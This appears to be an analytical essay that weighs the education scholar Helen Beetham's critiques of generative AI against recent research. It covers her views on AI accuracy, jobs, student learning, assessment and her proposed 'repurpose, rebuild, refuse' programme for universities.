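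Most answers people get from chatbots also can't be checked by a proof assistant such as Lean. Beetham cited a December 2024 test of factual accuracy in which the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic got fewer than half the questions right. That one test doesn't measure how often the models err in ordinary use, and it is weak evidence about models two years newer. Her more theoretical argument is confused. She wrote that the frequentist probability taught in schools measures whether something is true, while Bayesian probability measures the value of a bet. In the usual definitions, frequentist probability is how often something happens over many trials, and Bayesian probability is how strongly one should believe that a statement is true. The Bayesian definition therefore gives no reason to think that Bayesian methods are indifferent to truth.

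### Human-level AI and superintelligence

In the same 2025 post, Beetham wrote that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, is "impossible on principle". She attributed this view to a list of philosophers and computer scientists that includes Chollet. He does not belong on the list, because he designed the ARC puzzles to measure progress towards general intelligence and has founded a company to build it.

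The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gives her stronger support. Beetham uses his work to explain why the expert systems of the 1980s failed. Experts know facts and rules that can be written down, but they also have physical routines, a trained eye, memories of past cases and a sense of what is worth doing. Because this is an account of human expertise, test scores cannot refute it, but it also cannot establish that a system without those things will fail at a particular task. Research mathematics, for example, depends heavily on intuition and a feel for which problems matter, so a follower of Dreyfus might well have expected machines to fail at it.

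Beetham treats superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, mainly as a sales promise. She mocked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for having "postponed the rapture until 2029", and she opened the 2025 issue "Superintelligent research", listed by Reletter, with a researcher's boast that AI could complete a PhD in seconds. In *Turing's unreliable test* she links the idea to eugenics and intelligence testing, and says the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligence will require genetic enhancement. This misstates his position, because his book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats genetic selection as one possible route and is mostly about machines. The book also argues that such machines could destroy humanity, which Beetham's post does not discuss.

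### Jobs and money

In 2025, Beetham argued that AI made experts slower, even professional programmers, and had brought little benefit to the wider economy. In *After Expertise* she cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that generative AI might raise productivity by less than 0.55% over ten years.

Programmers are now the best test of the first claim. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share the firm later had to reverse did not rise. Developers under such an order have a reason to submit more and smaller changes, so the count may overstate the gain, but the result is hard to read as a slowdown.

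According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not keep pace. Much of the extra code evidently never becomes something people want to use. This gives Beetham a better case than the one she made in 2025, because she has always objected to counting output as value. Studies of programmers cannot settle Acemoglu's forecast, which covers the whole economy for a decade.

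She also feared that companies would give AI the routine tasks on which junior staff learn. This matters to her because of her "expertise paradox", the idea that AI helps people who are already expert and can hold back those who aren't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That figure alone does not show that AI caused the gap. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics, which reported the Canadian study in November 2026, said young Canadians were also losing out in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline there.

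Beetham was once more optimistic about graduates' prospects. In "Luckily, we love tedious work", a newsletter post that Belshaw quotes at length in *AI and bullshit jobs*, she compared what ChatGPT could do to the anthropologist David Graeber's "bullshit jobs", work that does not need doing. "If AI can 'do' your job, you deserve a better job", she wrote, and she expected the climate crisis alone to need more scientists, engineers and humanities graduates than universities could produce. Her advice assumed that AI would be good only at pointless work, which is hard to maintain now that AI can prove theorems.

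Her boldest financial claim was that generative AI "does not and cannot produce any value in the usual sense of profit" until people hand most knowledge production over to it. Anthropic's accounts, as *Fortune* reported them in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), put this in doubt. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, but had made an operating profit the quarter before. The much larger net loss, $23.3 billion, was mostly an accounting charge. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mainly on computing and infrastructure. Beetham's fear of over-investment could therefore prove justified even if the models keep improving, because they might still not earn enough to cover that spending.

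## What does she think universities should do about AI?

Since 2023 Beetham has argued that universities must decide together how to handle AI, instead of leaving each lecturer and student to work it out. In December 2023 she wanted universities to build open models together and bargain with the big AI companies, but by May 2025 she wanted them to refuse any partnerships with those companies.

### Shared models and honest conversations

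In her December 2023 keynote to the Association for Learning Technology, Beetham disputed the idea that people can use AI ethically without support from their institution. She thought they needed reliable information about the systems and a real alternative to using them, and that universities provided neither. In her follow-up post, she cited the draft of the EU's AI Act, which she read as classing all AI in education as high risk. The adopted Act classes only particular uses as high risk, such as deciding admissions, assessing students and monitoring exams. High-risk systems need risk assessments, good data, records and human oversight. Beetham could not see how universities would meet such requirements without building models themselves or joining an open project whose workings they could inspect.

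She expected rich universities to build their own models anyway, which would leave the others behind. After the talk, Simon Buckingham Shum pointed out that even the rich ones have far less money and computing power than the AI companies. Beetham replied that universities could contribute to public projects alongside libraries and museums, and pointed to examples in Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands. She admitted that she did not fully understand the technical challenges. She accepted that universities might have to deal with the big companies, in which case they could negotiate as a group, as UK universities already do over other digital services.

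On cheating, she said universities had no reliable way to detect AI-written work. She thought trying to detect it made students spend time or money disguising their text, and turned feedback into an arms race. She wrote that a university is lying to its students if it claims it can reliably detect AI, and is asking them to lie back if it forbids AI. She opposed banning the private use of chatbots.

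A ban would have affected nearly all students. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank, surveyed 1,041 undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*. It found that 88% had used generative AI for assessments, up from 53% a year earlier, and that 18% had put AI-generated text directly into their work.

Beetham preferred what she calls "accountable" assignments, in which students develop a position of their own and can answer for it. They might write in class without exam conditions, or hand in several versions and discuss each one. If she noticed clumsy generated text, she would ask the student how they had produced it and whether they could rewrite it to show they understood it.

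She accepted some uses of AI in class. Students could have a chatbot rephrase, shorten or comment on their own text, preferably in a closed system that would not reuse it for training. A lecturer could require AI when the task was to examine it, but otherwise should usually offer an alternative to using it. Beetham doubted that "prompt engineering", or writing instructions for a model, was worth teaching as a skill for graduate jobs. She described these suggestions as tentative and said she had not evaluated them with students.

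### The expertise paradox

Beetham's main worry about students' private use of AI is the expertise paradox. She told Pondering AI that experts can see where a shortcut is possible, catch the system's mistakes and think of new uses for it. Learners cannot yet do these things and often do not know which part of a task they are supposed to learn from.

Suppose a labour economist and a first-year student both have to write 1,000 words on whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Each asks a chatbot for a draft and receives the same competent essay. The economist sees that it treats one disputed study as settled and leaves out the research on working hours. She cuts a paragraph, adds the missing evidence and changes the conclusion. The chatbot has saved her an hour of typing, and she has used her own judgement to produce the finished piece.

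The student sees a better essay than he could have written. He checks that the references exist and changes some words. The essay may still pass, but the lecturer set it so that he would read two studies that disagree and have to decide which to believe, and he has not done that. He will be no better at it next year, when his lecturers assume that he can do it.

Beetham has since become less sure about the expert's side of the paradox. In an interview for the education software company Avallain, published by Vidal as *AI Can Fail You, and You Need to Understand How That Can Happen*, she said that expert use was not necessarily effective or safe, because checking the output takes time and may not catch everything. She was firmer about students. She tells her own, "I will not fail you for using AI", but adds that AI can fail them.

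### Do students learn less with a chatbot?

In the same interview, Beetham said that "paper after research paper" had shown that people who use generative AI for reading, writing or coding do not learn to do those tasks. Experiments on unrestricted use largely support this claim.

The best-known experiment took place in a Turkish high school. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), assigned nearly a thousand pupils to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor designed for the purpose or without AI. During practice, the pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, but in an exam without AI they scored 17% lower. The tutor used hints written by teachers and had instructions not to give away answers. It raised practice scores by 127% and avoided most of the harm in the exam, but the pupils who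 used it did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), studied 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, and they did not finish significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code. All the participants already programmed regularly, so even people with expertise in a field can lose out in Beetham's paradox when they are learning something new.

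But AI tutoring can also work very well. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues taught two physics lessons to 194 Harvard students. Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and the other in a class where students worked on problems together with help from instructors. The typical learning gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class, and students typically spent 49 minutes on the tutor's lesson, compared with an hour in class.

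This is awkward for Beetham, who told Vidal that she had not found an AI agent that worked well as a Socratic tutor, one that questions students instead of answering them. She also said that students learn more from teaching one another than from a chatbot, because they have to follow someone else's reasoning. The Harvard classes included this kind of group work and still did worse. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students straight after them, so it cannot show what they remembered months later.

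Beetham also argues that if teachers can define what their students need and check what the AI produces, they could probably adapt the lesson without an AI tutor. The Harvard instructors did put a lot of their own work into the tutor, including worked solutions for it to follow. But once they had written it, hundreds of students could work through the lesson at their own speed, which one lecturer in a classroom cannot offer. Her objection is stronger where a university buys a general chatbot and leaves students to use it on their own.

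None of these experiments involved essays, the kind of work Beetham writes about most. Mathematics and physics problems have right answers that a tutor can guide students towards. A tutor for the minimum-wage essay would have to help the student reach a view without supplying one, and the Harvard result provides little evidence about whether it could.

### Writing in order to pass

Beetham also blames universities for setting work that a chatbot can do. She calls this kind of student writing "passing", a term she takes from both the Turing test and exams. In Alan Turing's 1950 thought experiment, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Beetham points out that the person has already become rather like a machine, with no body or voice, only text. She compares the judge to a lecturer with two essays to mark. Downes, summarising her argument,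 quotes her view that most students experience academic English as "a profoundly 'other' discourse". They learn to imitate it to get marks.

Beetham told Pondering AI that universities had prepared the way for chatbots by rewarding a narrow, standard kind of essay. In the United States, essay-marking software scores features it can count, so teachers come to value those features too. Language models have been trained on vast amounts of this writing and can now produce more of it. She calls the process "pre-automation". She thinks the standard also favours white, middle-class men, and recalled that someone at university once praised her for "writing like a man".

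Her chapter on "passing" appears in UCL Press's *Critical Perspectives on Academic Writing* between two chapters that are more open to the technology. In one, Mike Groves and Klaus Mundt treat the constructive use of machine translation and generative AI as a skill for graduates. In the other, Adrian Wallbank asks whether ChatGPT can help students with learning differences develop their writing.

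Those chapters point to a difficulty for Beetham, because the students for whom academic English is most foreign, such as those who grew up speaking another language, may gain most from a program that can write it. She answers that universities should value more kinds of expression and pay for the teaching this requires. That would be fairer than correcting everyone towards one style, but students writing essays now will still be marked under the present rules. She acknowledges that AI has improved accessibility and says she does not want to trivialise those gains.

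Other researchers agree with her about assessment. In an article for Wonkhe, Pearson and Williams argue that AI exposed an existing crisis, because universities justify essays by saying that writing helps people learn, but mark only the finished product. Crawford (2026) similarly thinks AI has revealed that the evidence of individual students' learning was always weak.

Marking the process instead has its own risks. In a podcast conversation with Beetham, Audrey Watters worried about software from Turnitin, the plagiarism-detection company, that records a student's whole writing process. A university could buy this and say it was now assessing process. Beetham wants teachers to talk to students about drafts, which is much more expensive. She told Vidal that AI had already created a workload crisis for conscientious teachers, who struggle to work out from a partly generated essay what the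 student did and what help they need.

### AI realism

By 2025 Beetham thought an attitude she called "AI realism" was stopping universities from doing any of this. AI realism is the belief that no future without AI is possible, especially for graduates, so education can only adapt. She said on Pondering AI that few of the educators she met were still enthusiastic about AI, but that most were realists in this sense. She understood why, because she was in a dispute with a platform she had used for years, trying to opt out of its new AI features, and did not expect to win.

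Stephen Wheeler, a learning technologist at the University of Manchester, summarised the conversation with Watters. In *Reclaiming Pedagogical Agency in the Age of AI Realism*, Wheeler (2025) describes AI realism as a way for staff to cope with systems that are already arriving. Staff privately doubt the value of AI while their universities press them to adopt it.

Beetham seems to have used the phrase quite differently a year earlier. In her Oxford slides, *University learning in an age of ‘artificial intelligence’* (2024), "Towards AI realism" was the last of three "provocations", and realism was something to aim for. The slides do not define the term, but they present a history of the "fantasy" of AI, then alternative ideas about learning, and end by asking staff which definitions and choices would be useful to discuss with students. Realism here apparently meant a sober view of the technology.

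Holly Lewis used the phrase in a similarly positive way that month in *Toward AI Realism* (2024), published in Spectre. Carrigan's *Against Dan McQuillan’s AI realism and for Holly Lewis’s AI realism* (2024) quotes her as wanting critics to learn how the models work and examine their own urge to vilify or idealise them. Beetham does not appear to have explained why she changed the meaning.

Her later argument relied partly on her mistaken belief that AI systems had stopped improving, but the case against AI realism can still be made without it. Even if a machine can write a good history essay, whether history students should learn to write one is still an open question. It becomes more urgent as well, because students will want a better reason to learn than that the machine writes badly.

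### Repurpose, rebuild, refuse

Beetham set out her fullest programme in May 2025, when UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, invited contributions on AI and the future of education. *How the right to education is undermined by AI* starts from the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which says that education should aim at "the full development of the human personality". Beetham argues that AI threatens the right to education in several ways. Predictive systems make decisions about young people that nobody has to answer for. Generative systems take over cultural material and replace relationships with teachers. Talk of an "AI future" steers education towards insecure work supervised by algorithms.

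She grouped her proposed responses under three verbs:

- Repurpose: build small, publicly or community-owned models for local needs; teach students about AI's harms and inequities as well as its uses; set activities that reveal where it breaks down.
- Rebuild: keep valuable cultural material on machines that are not connected to a network; protect time for live writing, debate and making things by hand; negotiate assessment tasks with students.
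- Refuse: turn down partnerships with the AI industry; withhold data that could be used to build harmful systems; reject changes to working conditions that leave staff overworked, less secure or less skilled.

Much of the first group was already in her 2023 advice, but the refusals go much further, and some are hard to apply. She would refuse any system that "may be harmful, biased, unsustainable or unjust", but almost any language model *may* be biased, including the small public ones she wants universities to build. She also tells staff to refuse tasks that require a company's data system if they have no alternative. A permanent professor might manage that, but a teacher on a nine-month contract would risk not getting another. Beetham had said in 2023 that individuals should not have to carry this burden. Her answer in 2025 was solidarity between staff, students and institutions, which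 unions or university leaders would need to organise.

She objects to UNESCO's AI competency frameworks for teachers and students for the same reason. She called them "worthy aspirations" that people could achieve only with safe, ethical and reliable systems. She argued that by describing these aims as personal skills, UNESCO makes teachers and students responsible for problems that companies cause. Beetham knows such frameworks well from her work for Jisc, and she told Pondering AI that she had also helped the EU develop its framework for educators. The skills can still be useful despite her objection, since a teacher who understands AI can argue better against buying it.

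Beetham's recommendations to universities in *After Expertise* are more moderate. She asks them to keep training experts, because even a very good AI system is most useful to someone who knows the subject. She also wants them to keep generated text out of scholarly archives and preserve ways of working without AI. She says they should regulate AI to protect staff and student wellbeing, rather than concentrate on cheating, and agree with students to value the process of learning over performance. She accepts that this last change would mean slower courses and more paid teaching time, but does not estimate the cost.

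She was more hopeful in January 2026. The abstract of her lecture, published by Heriot-Watt University, describes teachers as caught between students who have taken up AI enthusiastically and universities that have built it into their services. She told them that teaching was "more necessary than ever", and spoke of possible futures for learning "with, alongside, and even without AI".

### The case for guided use

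Many educators share Beetham's diagnosis but would rather teach students to use AI well. Mark Carrigan, her Manchester colleague and former podcast partner, is one of the closest to her. *How the GAI Assessment Debate Has Led Us in the Wrong Direction* (Carrigan, 2025) includes a passage he wrote for a book in July 2024. In it, he agreed with other researchers that people selling "AI-proof" assessments greatly underestimated the models available at the time, and correctly warned that better ones would arrive before anyone read his words. Beetham had also rejected the idea of "LLM-proof" assignments, and Carrigan later praised the "repurpose" part of her programme, so they differ less than their reputations might suggest.

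Ken Hyland, a specialist in academic writing, makes a more direct case for adoption. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) draws on five studies comparing essays by ChatGPT and by students. ChatGPT's essays were fluent and coherent but weaker than the students' at taking a stance and engaging the reader. Hyland therefore suggests that students compare the two kinds of essay, revise AI drafts and design prompts, and that teachers change their marking criteria and pay more attention to the writing process.

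The University of Sydney reports that in one of its courses, students analysing a text for the first time could choose whether to use an AI agent, and could explain how and why they had used it. This gave students the choice that Beetham asked for in 2023.

Beetham already teaches with AI in much this way. She told Vidal that for three years she has had students generate teaching images from one of OpenAI's own sample prompts and compare them with images that educators chose or designed. She said the generated images are always terrible, and that working out why develops the students' judgement. She also gives students chatbot logs and asks whether the user is prompting the chatbot or the chatbot is prompting the user.

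She disagrees with advocates of guided use mainly about what happens after class. She thinks showing students good examples does little for those who turn to AI because they are anxious, short of confidence or afraid of missing out. She also considers prompt templates counterproductive, since filling in the gaps teaches students little about a model's limits. Hyland's exercises avoid that problem, but students can improve the stance of an AI draft only if they already recognise a weak stance, so someone has to teach them to recognise it first.

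Downes made different criticisms in response to her 2023 talk on academic writing. He agreed that assignments exist to help students think and communicate, but thought she took "the easy way out" by treating AI as a writing aid to use critically. He also thought her account of what the model does when it composes was better than her account of what the student does.

In the most recent year Beetham described to Vidal, several of her students went further than she had asked and objected to generating the images at all because of the environmental impact.
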